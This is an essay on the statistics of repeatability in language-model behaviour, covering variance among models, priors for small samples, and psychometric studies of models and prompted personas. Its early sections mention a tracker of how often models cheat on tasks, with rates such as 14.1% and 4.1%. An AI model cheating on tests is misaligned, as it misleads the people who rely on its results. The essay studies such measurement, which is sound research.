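Resampling also has to use the right unit. Tieman and Markou had 703 pairs of models, but each model appeared in 37 of them, so they calculated their uncertainty by resampling models instead of pairs. This method would be of little use with five models, because it could only draw from the same five.

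None of these methods detects what all the models have in common. If every developer trained on the same web pages and this made every model more polite, average politeness would rise but the differences between models would not change. The sample variance would then be too small, by the factor 1 − ρ given earlier, as an estimate for a population that includes models trained on other text.

### When the existing models are the whole population

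A company choosing a model in December 2026 wants to know how the models on sale differ, and it can fairly object that a hypothetical population of models is irrelevant to its choice. If a test covers every model on sale, it is a census, and a small k is not a defect. Similarly, if a teacher tests all five pupils in a class, the estimated spread of their abilities has measurement error from the tests but no sampling error.

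Statisticians express this as a difference between two variances, which Andrew Gelman set out in a 2005 paper on the analysis of variance. The finite-population variance describes the units at hand:

S² = Σ(αᵢ − ᾱ)² / (k − 1),

where ᾱ is the average of the k models' lasting deviations αᵢ. The superpopulation variance is V_A, which describes the wider population. The best estimate of both may be the same number, but their uncertainties are very different.

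In the earlier example, five models with 20 runs each gave an observed R of 0.40. If those five models are the whole population, run-to-run noise is the only source of uncertainty, and the interval for S² / (S² + V_W) is about 0.24 to 0.53. With 200 runs per model and the same observed value, the interval shrinks to about 0.35 to 0.45. With unlimited runs it shrinks to a point, because no models are left unsampled. If the five were instead a sample from a larger population, extra runs could not substitute for more models.

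This is the best defense of a study with few frontier models, and it works for claims about only the models studied. A researcher can claim that those models differ in how often they cheat, that most of the variance lies within models, or that the models would probably rank in the same order in new runs, but can't extend these claims to language models in general.

A census also has to be complete and current. Gray Swan's 20 models are a minority of the 78 releases in its tracker, so someone has to justify which releases count as the population. That population also changes quickly. The tracker's four newest reports are all dated between November 12 and 18, 2026. A buyer who relied on the figure for Claude Opus 5 would have expected 14.1% cheating from its successor, whose rate was 4.1%. Anyone who uses today's differences to predict next year's models is again treating the current models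 as a sample, and probably a poor one, since new releases are descendants of old ones and not fresh draws from the same population.

With fewer than about five independent models, every method for clustered data is highly unreliable, so Lin similarly advises treating the results as essentially descriptive and not generalizing beyond the models tested. If the researcher draws test questions at random from a defined set, the results can still support claims about how these particular models would answer the rest of the set.

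### What a prior can add

Bayesian analysis can partly make up for a small sample. It combines the data with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value was before the data were collected. A prior can exclude impossible values, such as a standard deviation of 84 points among cheating rates. It can stop software from reporting a variance of exactly zero when five models happen to have similar averages. It can also include what researchers have learned from larger groups of models. For instance, if 40 open models showed small differences, the prior can make very large differences less plausible.

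For the same five cheating rates, the answer depends heavily on the prior. This example keeps the assumption of normality for simplicity. If the prior makes every standard deviation from 0 to 50 points equally plausible, the 95% interval runs from 18 to 49 points. If the prior allows only 0 to 30 points, the interval runs from 17 to 30. The lower limit hardly moves because five rates this scattered rule out a very small spread. The upper limit stays just below whatever maximum the researcher chose, because the data contain almost no information about it. Only more models, or good evidence about comparable ones, could provide that information.

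A researcher who uses a prior should therefore report the result under at least two defensible priors. If the conclusion holds under each, as the lower limit does here, it rests at least partly on the data from the five models. Otherwise it comes mainly from the prior, and its credibility depends on the evidence for that prior. A researcher who bases the prior on 40 small open models, for example, would need to argue that frontier models vary as much as small ones do.

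## Studies that treat each model as one individual

Six recent studies count each language model as one individual, in samples of 9 to 56 models. Most of their data are questionnaire answers, and all their models are older than those in the cheating table. None of the six reports a statistic called repeatability for models. They report correlations between runs, effect sizes and shares of variance, so a reader has to check which observations each statistic groups together before using it as evidence about V_A.

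### Steadiness from run to run

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) comes closest to estimating repeatability as an ecologist would. Contreras wrote 300 questionnaire items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers, and gave each item 30 times to each of 25 models from 17 developers, always in a fresh conversation. Using factor analysis on the 240 items with a five-point agreement scale, Contreras kept 100 and grouped them into scales for responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

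The models' scores from runs 1 to 15 correlated with their scores from runs 16 to 30 at between 0.965 (deference) and 0.994 (verbosity). This is a correlation across models, so it reflects V_A, as R does. If each half is an average of 15 runs, the correlation describes averages, like the poplar clones' 0.93. Undoing the averaging with

R = r / (15 − 14r)

gives 0.65 for deference and 0.92 for verbosity in a single run. These are cautious values, because even a single run averages at least ten items from separate conversations and should contain little noise. With 25 models, the interval around 0.65 would be about 0.52 to 0.78.

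Deference has the lowest correlation because the models differ little on it. Their self-ratings are all low, between 1.01 and 1.98 out of 5. The ratio of noise variance to among-model variance is (1 − r) / r, which is 0.036 for deference and 0.009 for responsiveness, where r = 0.991. The models' averages have a standard deviation of 0.32 points on deference and 0.66 on responsiveness. Multiplying each ratio by the square of the standard deviation gives noise variances of 0.0037 and 0.0040, so the models' answers are about equally consistent on both scales.

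Contreras also avoids pseudoreplication. The factor analysis weights each of a model's 15 runs by 1/15, so the 375 rows of data count as 25 models. The paper adds that the high correlations show how consistently these 25 models generate answers, not whether the five scales would fit a new sample of models.

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, reached a much less favorable conclusion from more than two million responses. Using their test framework, PERSIST, they gave each model a personality questionnaire 250 times. Each time, they asked the questions one after another in a single conversation, in a different order. They set the temperature to 0 to minimize variation from sampling. Even for models with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to the same question had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale. The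 study covers 25 open models according to its abstract, but the main question-order experiments cover 23, all from Meta, Alibaba or Google.

A standard deviation of 0.3 corresponds to a V_W of 0.09. R would then be 0.5 if the models' true averages on a question also had a standard deviation of 0.3, and 0.8 if that standard deviation were 0.6. Tosato and colleagues measure the variation within models thoroughly but do not compare it with the variance among them, so the instability they found is compatible with a low R or a fairly high one.

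The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they repeated different procedures. Contreras asked every item in its own conversation, so no answer could influence another. In PERSIST a model could see its earlier answers, so reordering the questions changed what it had seen before each one. Models that reasoned before answering usually gave more variable answers. Rewording the questions also made the four largest models in that comparison more variable. Keeping the earlier questions in the conversation tended to make large models more consistent and small ones much less consistent. An R estimated in one of these set-ups would not necessarily hold in another.

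### ICCs and effect sizes for nine deployed models

Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine commercial models 157 items from seven questionnaires, on subjects from personality to sadistic impulses. Every model answered the set five times in Chinese and five times in English, with each item sent as a separate request. The item-level ICCs were high for most models.

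As in the study by Bodroža and colleagues, these ICCs group one model's answers in one language by item. They therefore measure how stable the model's answer profile is, not how much models differ. The paper also gives ICCs for whole dimensions, such as agreeableness, without specifying the groups. If the groups are models, these ICCs are close to repeatabilities. The separate ICCs for each combination of model and dimension cannot be read this way, because each uses only one model.

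The calculation also leaves out any item that a model failed to answer in any of the five administrations. DeepSeek-V3.2 left 38% of items unanswered, even though the software tried each one up to five times. The ICCs for this model therefore cover only the remaining items, which are probably the ones it answers most consistently.

Other results in the paper are better evidence that the nine models differ. Scores depended on the model in 19 of 20 dimensions after correction for multiple testing. Shao and colleagues treat the models as fixed effects and limit this finding to the versions they tested, which is appropriate for nine products chosen by hand. Their measure of effect size is partial eta-squared,

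η² = SS_model / (SS_model + SS_error),

where SS is a sum of squares. It is not a repeatability, because it does not subtract the noise in each model's average. With nine models, two languages and five repeats, it would average 0.10 even if the models did not differ at all.

They also trained classifiers to recognize which model had produced a set of answers. When they held out one of the five runs, the best classifier identified the model in that run about 84% of the time, against 11% by chance. When they trained on one language and tested on the other, the best accuracy was 78% in one direction and 73% in the other. Some differences among the nine models therefore persist across languages. High accuracy does not imply a large V_A, though, because a classifier with 157 answers can combine many small differences.

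### Differences in level and differences in pattern

One model can give higher ratings than another across the board, or it can rate some items higher and others lower. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, separated these two kinds of difference using 74.9 million ratings. Ten open-weight models rated more than 100,000 words on 14 qualities, such as how pleasant, how exciting or how masculine a word is. Each model rated each word five times at temperature 1. For every quality, the researchers fitted a crossed model:

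rating = overall average + word + model + model-by-word + residual

On average, the word term accounted for 32.1% of the variance, which reflects agreement among the models about which words rank high. The model-by-word term accounted for 16.9% on average, from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for association with men or women. Kriegmair and Wulff call this term "machine individuality".

It differs from trait repeatability in ecology. Words take the place that personas had in the bluntness example, and for a claim about ratings of words in general, the interaction between model and word is part of the noise. The numerator of trait repeatability is therefore only the model term, or main effect, which captures whether a model rates all words higher than other models do. Kriegmair and Wulff call this term "bias" and treat it as something to remove. They plot its size for each quality but give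 no numbers, and they say only that it is substantial for morality.

The printed figures do set limits. The model term and the residual together make up the remaining 51.0% of the variance, so repeatability across words could be anything from 0 to 0.51. For a claim about one particular word, the variance among words drops out and the interaction joins the numerator. Using the average shares, R is then

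(model term + 16.9) / 67.9,

which is at least 0.25. If the model term were 10%, for example, R would be 0.10 across words and 0.40 for a single word.

The variance among models is also estimated from only ten models, so its upper 95% limit would be about seven times the lower one, however many words the models rate. The interaction is estimated from more than 100,000 words per model, so it describes these ten models very precisely, but not language models in general. For all 14 qualities, the interaction was larger than in data simulated without one. With about 5.4 million ratings per quality, such a test would detect even a tiny effect, so the size of the interaction is more informative than its significance.

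Some of the interaction may come from differences in how models use the scale. Suppose two models agree completely about which words are masculine, but one rates feminine words at 1 and masculine words at 7, while the other rates them at 3 and 5. If the list has equal numbers of feminine and masculine words, both models average 4, so the model term is zero and the whole difference between them counts as interaction.

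Another of Kriegmair and Wulff's analyses suggests that models differ in more than how widely they spread their ratings. They predicted each model's word-by-word deviations on one quality from its deviations on the other 13. On average, these predictions explained 1.74 to 3.43 times as much variance, depending on the model, as predictions from other models' deviations. If models differed only in spread, another model's deviations should predict about equally well, because a regression rescales them. The ten models therefore seem to have distinctive patterns of judgment, although Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether these patterns affect what the models do elsewhere.

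*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* analyzes the answers of 50 models to 45 questionnaires on subjects such as personality, anxiety, values and well-being. The researchers reduced each questionnaire to one score per model, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores that varies most among the models. This first component accounted for 47.1% of the variance, and the second for only 12.0%. Items about feelings, sensations and other inner experiences tended to correlate positively with the first component, and socially desirable statements tended to correlate negatively. The component therefore seems to reflect partly how readily a model attributes experiences to itself and partly how socially desirable its answers are.

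The 47.1% is not a repeatability either, because its denominator is the variance of the models' observed scores, with no separate estimate of the variance within a model. Only three items appeared twice with the same prompt, and the two answers matched 70.5% of the time. The researchers also rescaled every questionnaire to have the same variance among models, which removes any information about how large the differences between models are.

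The size of the component is still good evidence that the models differ. If the scores of 50 models on 45 questionnaires were independent noise, the first component would account for only about 8% of the variance. Something must shift many of a model's scores in the same direction, and chance variation in single answers is unlikely to do that.

### Lasting differences that come from response bias

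A lasting difference in questionnaire scores may have little to do with the trait the questionnaire is meant to measure. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a 300-item personality inventory. Some items are forward-keyed, such as "I worry about things" for neuroticism, and others are reverse-keyed, such as "I keep my cool". A neurotic respondent agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, while a respondent who simply favors high numbers agrees with both.

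Call a model's position on the trait θ and its bias toward high or low numbers b, both measured from the middle of the scale. Its average answer is then θ + b on forward-keyed items and −θ + b on reverse-keyed ones. If θ and b vary independently, with variances V_θ and V_b, the correlation between the two averages across models is

ρ = (V_b − V_θ) / (V_b + V_θ),

and the share of the variance due to bias is (1 + ρ) / 2. For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 among 20,993 people and +0.68 among the 56 models. Bias therefore accounts for 9% of the variance among the people and 84% among the models. Across the five traits in the inventory, its share was 9% to 16% for people and 81% to 90% for models.

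The mix of items can therefore change the repeatability of a score. Researchers normally reverse the answers to reverse-keyed items before averaging. If a proportion p of the items is reverse-keyed, a model's true score becomes θ + (1 − 2p)b, and the among-model variance is

V_A = V_θ + (1 − 2p)²V_b.

Suppose V_θ = 0.16 and V_b = 0.84, as for neuroticism, and V_W = 0.10. A questionnaire with no reverse-keyed items then has R = 1.00 / 1.10 = 0.91. If half the items are reverse-keyed, the bias cancels and R falls to 0.16 / 0.26 = 0.62, although the models are the same and V_W has not changed.

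Five of the 56 models answered every item with the same number. Their answers were perfectly consistent but contained no information about the models' personalities.

Meyer and colleagues conclude that apparent profiles are artifacts of the instrument and not properties of the models. They make a strong case that the profiles do not measure the intended traits. But the response bias itself seems to be a property of the models, because they found that its direction and size were stable within a model, though more so within one inventory than between questionnaires and behavioral tasks. A lasting preference for high numbers belongs in V_A, just as the effect of living on a rich food patch does in Wilson's example. It supports a claim about how models answer questionnaires, but not about neuroticism.

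Their percentages mainly describe fairly small models, since 46 of the 56 are open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The ten proprietary models were less biased on average, scoring 0.23 on an index where the open models averaged 0.48 and the average human profile scored 0.09. The researchers set the temperature to 0 and did not repeat the test under identical conditions, so their data can't be used to estimate run-to-run variance or R.

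Response bias could also inflate the figures in the other studies. About half of Contreras's original items were reverse-keyed, but few of these remained in the final scales for boldness and verbosity. Those two scales have the highest correlations between runs (0.992 and 0.994), as one would expect if a lasting bias added to V_A, but this is slight evidence because responsiveness is almost as high, at 0.991. In the word ratings, only pleasantness has the equivalent of reverse-keyed items. The models rated separately how positive and how negative each word is, and the researchers subtracted the second rating from the first, which cancels a general preference for high numbers. For the other qualities, such as masculinity, a model's high average could reflect either a view about words or a preference for high numbers, so Kriegmair and Wulff have good reason to be wary of the model term.

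The differences among models also depend on whom the prompt asks them to answer as. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, asking models to answer as a typical human reduced the variance of their answers to an item by about 61% on average, compared with a neutral prompt. Asking them to answer as themselves, using whatever in their own functioning resembles the human experience, raised the variance by about 20%. These variances include noise as well as V_A, so the exact change in V_A is unknown. On one summary score, the models' rankings under the neutral prompt and the prompt to answer as themselves correlated at only 0.48. Repeatability estimates from one such prompt should therefore be reported with the prompt used.

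### Models from the same developer

Models from the same developer are not always similar. Among the nine models that Shao and colleagues tested, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same scores on most of the 20 dimensions, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini were fairly close. But Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite differed clearly, for example on conscientiousness and moral disengagement. The shares of items they left unanswered also differed, at 16.8% and 1.9%. Including a second Claude model therefore adds little to an estimate of V_A, while including a second Gemini model adds more.

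Two models from the same developer can score very differently. On the first component in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34, the lowest of the 50 models. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.52 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −7.54. The component's standard deviation across the models is about 4.6 (its variance is 47.1% of 45). If the scores were normally distributed, two models picked at random would differ by at least as much as the two GPT models about 7% of the time. The paper presents these pairs as examples of large differences, so they are not evidence that models from one developer usually differ this much.

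Shao and colleagues also compared three models from Chinese developers with the six others, and here they correctly used the model rather than the run as the unit. There are 84 ways to choose three models out of nine, so no p-value in this test can be lower than 1/84, or about 0.012. After their correction for 20 dimensions, at least five dimensions would have to reach that minimum for any to be significant. They describe the comparison as exploratory, and nine models can't support a stronger claim.

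### Repeatable answers and repeatable conduct

In Contreras's study, the models' self-descriptions were steady but hardly predicted behavior. Contreras collected 2,500 replies to 20 everyday requests, and 151 people rated 300 of the replies for the five qualities that the questionnaire measures. Across the 25 models, self-descriptions and human ratings correlated at only 0.09 on average, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18.

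For guardedness, the trait raters measured most reliably, the correlation between models' self-reports and raters' scores was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6's self-reported guardedness was about two standard deviations below the mean, but raters placed it slightly above the mean. Llama 4 Maverick's self-report was slightly below average, and raters placed it nearly two standard deviations above. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but its interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70, and self-reported verbosity correlated only 0.12 with the number of words the models wrote.

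Noise in the human ratings cannot explain most of this gap. The reliability of the models' average ratings was between 0.31 and 0.62, which would still have allowed correlations with self-description of 0.55 to 0.78. Three language models that judged the replies separately agreed with the people at 0.51 on average. Raters could evidently see differences among the models that the self-descriptions did not reflect. Contreras accepts that the gap may instead have arisen because 20 requests brought out too little of the relevant behavior.

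The format of the questions may also contribute to the mismatch between self-description and behavior. Contreras wrote 60 of the questionnaire items as short scenarios in which the model chooses what it would do. Scores on these scenarios had an average correlation of −0.067 with scores on the agreement items for the same tendencies, so even the two kinds of self-description don't match each other.

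The human ratings also allow a rough estimate of the repeatability of the conduct itself. Each model's average is based on a median of 37 ratings. Using 37 instead of 15 in the earlier formula to undo that averaging gives an R of about 0.01 to 0.04 for one person's rating of one reply. The rest of the variance comes from differences among requests, replies and raters. This R is not directly comparable with the 0.65 to 0.92 for self-description, because each of those scores averages ten or more items. Still, such a low R means that one rated reply reveals very little about how a model differs from others, even though averages over many replies reveal some differences.

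High repeatability on a questionnaire is not evidence of repeatable conduct, and it does not show which models behave more cautiously or boldly. Jung and colleagues found a similar mismatch between sexism scores and reference letters. Twenty-five models are too few to rule out moderate correlations for particular scales, and Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models.

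### Claims the six studies can support

In the table, "model version" means a model that researchers accessed through a provider's service and identified by its version name.

| Study | Unit | Number | Developers | Repeats | Main statistic | Permitted claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contreras | Weights or model version | 25 | 17 | 30 runs | Correlation between runs of 0.965 to 0.994 | These models describe themselves steadily and differently |
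| Tosato and colleagues | Weights | 23 in the main experiments | 3 | 250 question orders | Standard deviation above 0.3 within large models | Answers from these models change with question order |
| Shao and colleagues | Model version | 9 | 6 | 5 in each of two languages | ICCs over items; model effects in 19 of 20 dimensions | These nine products have distinguishable answer profiles |
| Kriegmair and Wulff | Weights | 10 | 8 | 5 ratings per word | Model-by-word share of 16.9% | These ten models judge particular words in lastingly different ways |
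| *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* | Weights or model version | 50 | 16 | Almost none | First component with 47.1% of variance | Differences among these models' questionnaire scores lie largely along one dimension |
| Meyer and colleagues | Weights or model version | 56 | 5 for the ten proprietary models; many for the open ones | None under identical conditions | Bias share of 81% to 90% | Most variation among these models' personality answers comes from response bias |

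## Studies that treat each persona as one individual

A researcher with too few models can treat each persona as an individual. The researcher can prompt one model to answer as a nurse, a truck driver or a retired colonel, and use a short program to combine attributes into thousands of personas, so the number of models no longer limits k. With 1,144 personas measured three times each, as in *The Chameleon's Limit*, an observed R of 0.50 has a 95% interval of about 0.47 to 0.53, far narrower than five models could give. But the interval describes personas on one model, so k is still 1 for any claim about differences among models.

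### How researchers build the sample

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, gave 18 models two personality questionnaires, one with 300 items and one with 44. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. Calculating the usual statistics required variation among respondents, so each prompt combined one of 50 short self-descriptions (for instance, a mother who lives by a lake and owns an upholstery shop), one of five introductory phrases and one of five versions of the answer scale. This produced 1,250 simulated respondents per model (50 × 5 × 5).

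On the longer questionnaire, Cronbach's alpha for the five traits ranged from 0.95 to 0.97 for GPT-4o and from 0.95 to 0.98 for Google's Flan-PaLM 540B. For PaLM 62B, which had no training in following instructions, it ranged from −0.55 to 0.67. Alpha compares items within a single administration, so it does not measure repeatability. It also increases with the number of items. Each trait has 60 items, so an alpha of 0.95 requires an average correlation between items of only about 0.24.

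The design has no exact repeats, because the team took the model's most probable answer option, and the same prompt should give the same answer again. The 25 wordings around each self-description can serve as repeats. Grouping the published answers by self-description could show how consistent a persona's score is across wordings, with k = 50 personas and n = 25 wordings each. Treating the 1,250 respondents as separate individuals would be pseudoreplication. Even 50 is slightly high, because two of the self-descriptions, both of a widow who wants to be a famous photographer, are almost identical. Serapio-García and colleagues warn that reusing the personas leaves too little random variation for conventional factor analysis.

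### Direct estimates

*The Chameleon's Limit* estimates R for personas directly. The researchers combined 26 attributes, including age, country, occupation, politics and a low, neutral or high level of each of five personality traits. They discarded contradictory combinations, such as a five-year-old accountant, and kept 1,144 personas. Eight models then wrote three self-introductions for each persona. The researchers calculated a one-way ICC, grouped by persona, for seven features of the text, such as length, hedging rate and first-person pronoun rate.

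In a separate task, each persona answered a 44-item personality questionnaire once. The last column of the table gives the gap, in standard deviations, between personas assigned a high level of a trait and those assigned a low level, averaged over the five traits.

| Model | Trained for role-play | Mean R for text features | Gap between high and low personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | No | 0.505 | 4.2 |
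| Qwen3-30B-A3B | No | 0.412 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | No | 0.338 | 13.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 0.328 | 7.8 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | Yes | 0.275 | 4.1 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | Yes | 0.231 | 9.6 |
| HER-32B | Yes | 0.221 | 11.0 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | Yes | 0.166 | 1.1 |

The four models trained for role-play have the lowest repeatabilities. With MiniMax-M2-Her, two introductions by one persona differ almost as much as introductions by two different personas. Repeated openings may partly explain Qwen3-4B's higher repeatability, since 13.6% of its introductions open with the same sentence pattern, which reduces the variation within each persona (V_W). But they can't fully explain it, because CoSER-Llama-8B used one opening pattern even more often (20.5%) and has an R of only 0.275.

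The same personas appear much more repeatable on the questionnaire. If equal numbers of personas have high and low levels of a trait and the gap between them is d standard deviations, the assigned level accounts for d² / (d² + 4) of the variance, which is 0.98 for Qwen3-32B. Assuming the gap would recur on a second test, R is at least 0.98 for a trait written into the prompt, compared with 0.34 for features of the text that the prompt doesn't mention. Human groups usually differ by 0.1 to 0.5 standard deviations on such traits.

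*Answering the persona, not the person* bases each of its 14,000 personas on one respondent to the European Social Survey. A persona lists 31 of the respondent's attributes: country, nine facts such as age and health, and 21 personal values. For each of 1,000 randomly chosen personas, GPT-5-mini answered 15 attitude questions three times, always in a separate call. The mean ICC over the 15 questions was 0.825.

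The researchers also divided each variance by the variance in the matched people's answers to the same question. On this scale, GPT-5-mini's answers had a total variance of 0.616, with 0.098 within personas and 0.518 among them. Reporting both components prevents some misreadings of the ICC. Interest in politics had the lowest ICC of the 15 questions, at 0.645, yet repeated answers matched 92.1% of the time, more often than for any other question. Nearly all the personas were "quite interested", so the answers varied little within or among personas. Answers about loyalty to leaders had almost six times as much within-persona variance but a higher ICC, 0.781, because the personas differed far more from one another.

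The paper's main finding, termed over-determination, is that a persona's attributes determine the model's answers much more strongly than they determine a real person's. The 31 attributes predicted 0.192 of the variance in people's answers. Relative to that same human variance, they accounted for 0.468 in GPT-5-mini and 0.617 in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The remaining 0.808 among people comes from factors the attributes omit, such as personal history and passing moods, and from measurement error. Asking GPT-5-mini the same question again added variation equal to only 12% of that 0.808.

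These figures do not show that personas are more repeatable than people, because much of the 0.808 could come from lasting differences between people with similar attributes. An ICC of 0.825 also does not show that a persona resembles the person it is based on. GPT-5-mini's answers correlated at only 0.26 with those of the matched individuals, compared with 0.44 for a simple regression on the same attributes.

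### Variance that the researcher chooses

Whoever writes the personas partly determines V_A. In this invented example, one model plays two sets of characters, and a test scores their boldness from 0 to 10. The figures are the characters' true average scores.

| Mild set | Boldness | Extreme set | Boldness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Librarian | 4.6 | Hermit | 1 |
| Dentist | 4.8 | Nervous clerk | 3 |
| Bus driver | 5.0 | Bus driver | 5 |
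| Florist | 5.2 | Mountain guide | 7 |
| Chef | 5.4 | Pirate captain | 9 |

Suppose that V_W is 0.50 for every character. The mild set has V_A = 0.10 and R = 0.10 / 0.60 = 0.17. The extreme set has V_A = 10 and R = 10 / 10.50 = 0.95. R differs even though the model is the same and varies equally within each character. A few extreme characters are enough to change R. If 4% of a large population resembled the extreme set and 96% the mild one, V_A and R would both be about 0.50.

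A similar problem arose in *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (Mercer, Martin and Swatton, 2025), which recreated the 2004 study behind HEXACO, a personality inventory with six dimensions, one of which is honesty-humility. GPT-4 wrote the biographies of the simulated participants and then rated each participant on about 1,700 adjectives. In one population, GPT-4 also chose the professions. It produced only 83, with 20 architects and 20 entrepreneurs, and tended to give people mild faults like bad time management. Every participant had the same rating for 44 adjectives, including "dishonest" and "deceitful", so R for those adjectives would be undefined.

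For the other population, the team supplied occupations in the proportions found in the census of England and Wales and obtained a wider range of faults. The 310 participants had 272 occupations, and only seven adjectives had no variance. Honesty had not emerged as a dimension in the population of professionals, but it was often the strongest dimension in this one. A researcher who studied only the first population might have concluded that GPT-4's characters do not differ in honesty.

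More detailed persona descriptions can also change the variance. Wang, Zou and Jiang (2025) report in *Generative Personality Simulation via Theory-Informed Structured Interview* that personas built from a structured interview gave personality data with more human-like variety.

Drawing personas from a survey limits the researcher's freedom, but the researcher still decides which facts go into the prompt. *Answering the persona, not the person* deleted the three most influential attributes for each question, and the total variance of GPT-5-mini's answers fell from 0.613 to 0.428. If V_W stayed near 0.098, R fell from about 0.84 to 0.77.

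Some attributes almost contain the answer to a question. One of the 21 values, the importance of following rules and doing as one is told, accounts for 67% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers about whether children should learn obedience. On that question, the attributes produced 1.217 human units of variance, more than the total variance among the people.

In a further experiment, Serapio-García and colleagues deliberately set personality traits in the prompt, using adjectives such as "talkative" at nine levels of intensity. In 11 of the 12 models they tested, the average rank correlation between the prompted level and the questionnaire score was at least 0.80. A high R for such personas mainly shows that the model follows instructions.

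### Personas that answer alike

*The Chameleon's Limit* documents persona collapse, in which personas that should behave differently give similar answers. A long list of descriptions therefore does not guarantee many different characters. CoSER-Llama-8B chose the midpoint of the scale for 83.7% of its answers to the personality questionnaire. Qwen3-4B gave the same rating for all 1,144 personas in 17 of 131 moral dilemmas.

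R does not reliably reveal collapse. It falls if all the personas converge on one answer, but it can stay high if they gather in a few clusters. For example, if half of 1,000 personas average 2 on a five-point scale, the other half average 4, and V_W is 0.05, then V_A is 1 and R is 0.95, although there are only two kinds of character. Adding personas did not solve the problem in practice. As the researchers increased the sample from 50 to 1,100, the models' answers covered only slightly more of the range found among 2,058 people, so the larger k gave a more precise description of a population that was still narrow. Plotting the personas' averages before reporting R is therefore worthwhile.

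A persona's score may also not measure the trait it is named after. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave a 60-item questionnaire to 100 personas on each of three models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. When people answer this questionnaire, factor analysis sorts the items into five groups that match the five traits. No model's answers showed that pattern. The researchers also measured how well the five-factor model fitted the data, using an index on which 0.95 is acceptable. The language models scored between 0.24 and 0.58. People scored 0.71 on a similar questionnaire, so human data also fail this strict test, but by less.

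Alpha averaged over the five traits was still between 0.70 and 0.94, which most psychologists would accept. A persona's "extraversion" score could likewise be highly repeatable without measuring extraversion.

Later results are more favorable to large models but do not remove the doubt. Serapio-García and colleagues found in an exploratory analysis that over 72% of items fell under the expected trait for GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B, compared with less than 45% for Llama 2-Chat 7B. Mercer and colleagues found a coherent structure in GPT-4's census-based population, but ten dimensions described it more reliably than the six found in people.

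### What the estimate is good for

Despite these problems, R still measures how strongly a given kind of prompt determines a given model's behavior, as long as the population of prompts is defined. Game studios and companies that simulate survey respondents need to know this.

The population is easiest to defend when the personas come from a random draw, as in the European Social Survey sample. That sample has 500 people from each of 28 countries, so it over-represents small countries relative to Europe's population, but another team could draw a comparable one. A hand-written list has no sampling rule, so its R applies only to those characters or to others the same writer might plausibly have added.

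To learn whether a prompt creates a character with dispositions beyond its instructions, researchers should measure a behavior that the prompt neither states nor comes close to implying. They should also reword each persona's description between repeats, so that R does not depend on one wording.

### The default assistant

Unlike a prompted role, the default assistant comes from training. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reports that modern models consistently score high on openness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism, but that assigning a persona changes these scores.

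Each model has only one default assistant. Sühr and colleagues tried to test GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without personas. At temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1, responses to most items did not vary, and factor analysis was impossible. Researchers therefore need to compare models to find out whether assistants differ in lasting ways, because adding more prompted roles cannot show this.

The assistant may still influence every role. In the European Social Survey, 20.1% of people said they were not at all interested in politics, but the models gave that answer only 0.1% of the time. Mercer and colleagues suspect that safety training explains why all their participants rejected adjectives like "sadistic". R for personas does not measure an influence that shifts every persona equally, even if that influence is the most lasting feature of the model's behavior.

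Sometimes the model responds entirely as the assistant instead of as the persona. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, HER-32B occasionally refused to write an introduction for someone with an intellectual disability, on the grounds that the result might be demeaning. Scoring this refusal as the persona's behavior would mistake the assistant for the persona.

### One persona on two models

Researchers can give the same description to two models, which raises the question of whether they are then measuring one individual or two. Part of the answer is a calculation. With persona variance V_P and weights-by-persona variance V_WP, the personas' true averages on two models have an expected correlation of

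V_P / (V_P + V_WP).

In the bluntness example, this is 0.35 / 0.45 = 0.78. A value near 1 would mean that changing the model preserves the differences among the characters.

Mercer and colleagues provide some evidence on whether personas stay the same across models. They scored their 310 census-based personas from GPT-4's adjective ratings, then gave the same personas a 100-item questionnaire on four models. The average absolute correlation with the adjective scores was 0.765 for GPT-4 itself, 0.751 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.712 for Phi-4 and 0.217 for Llama 3.2 3B. GPT-4's own figure is the right baseline because it already reflects the switch from adjectives to a questionnaire. Compared with that baseline, moving the personas to Claude lowered the correlation by only 0.014. Phi-4 is a weaker test because its training drew on GPT-4. Llama's low figure could mean that it plays different characters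 or that its answers are noisy, and separating the two would require repeating the questionnaire.

Correlations also ignore differences in average answers. When Gemini and GPT-5-mini were given the same 14,000 survey personas and asked whether most people can be trusted, Gemini's answers averaged 0.56 human standard deviations below the real respondents', and GPT-5-mini's averaged 0.49 above. The average persona was about one standard deviation more trusting on one model than on the other. Even if both models ranked the personas identically, a persona that shifted this much would be a poor example of one individual behaving consistently.

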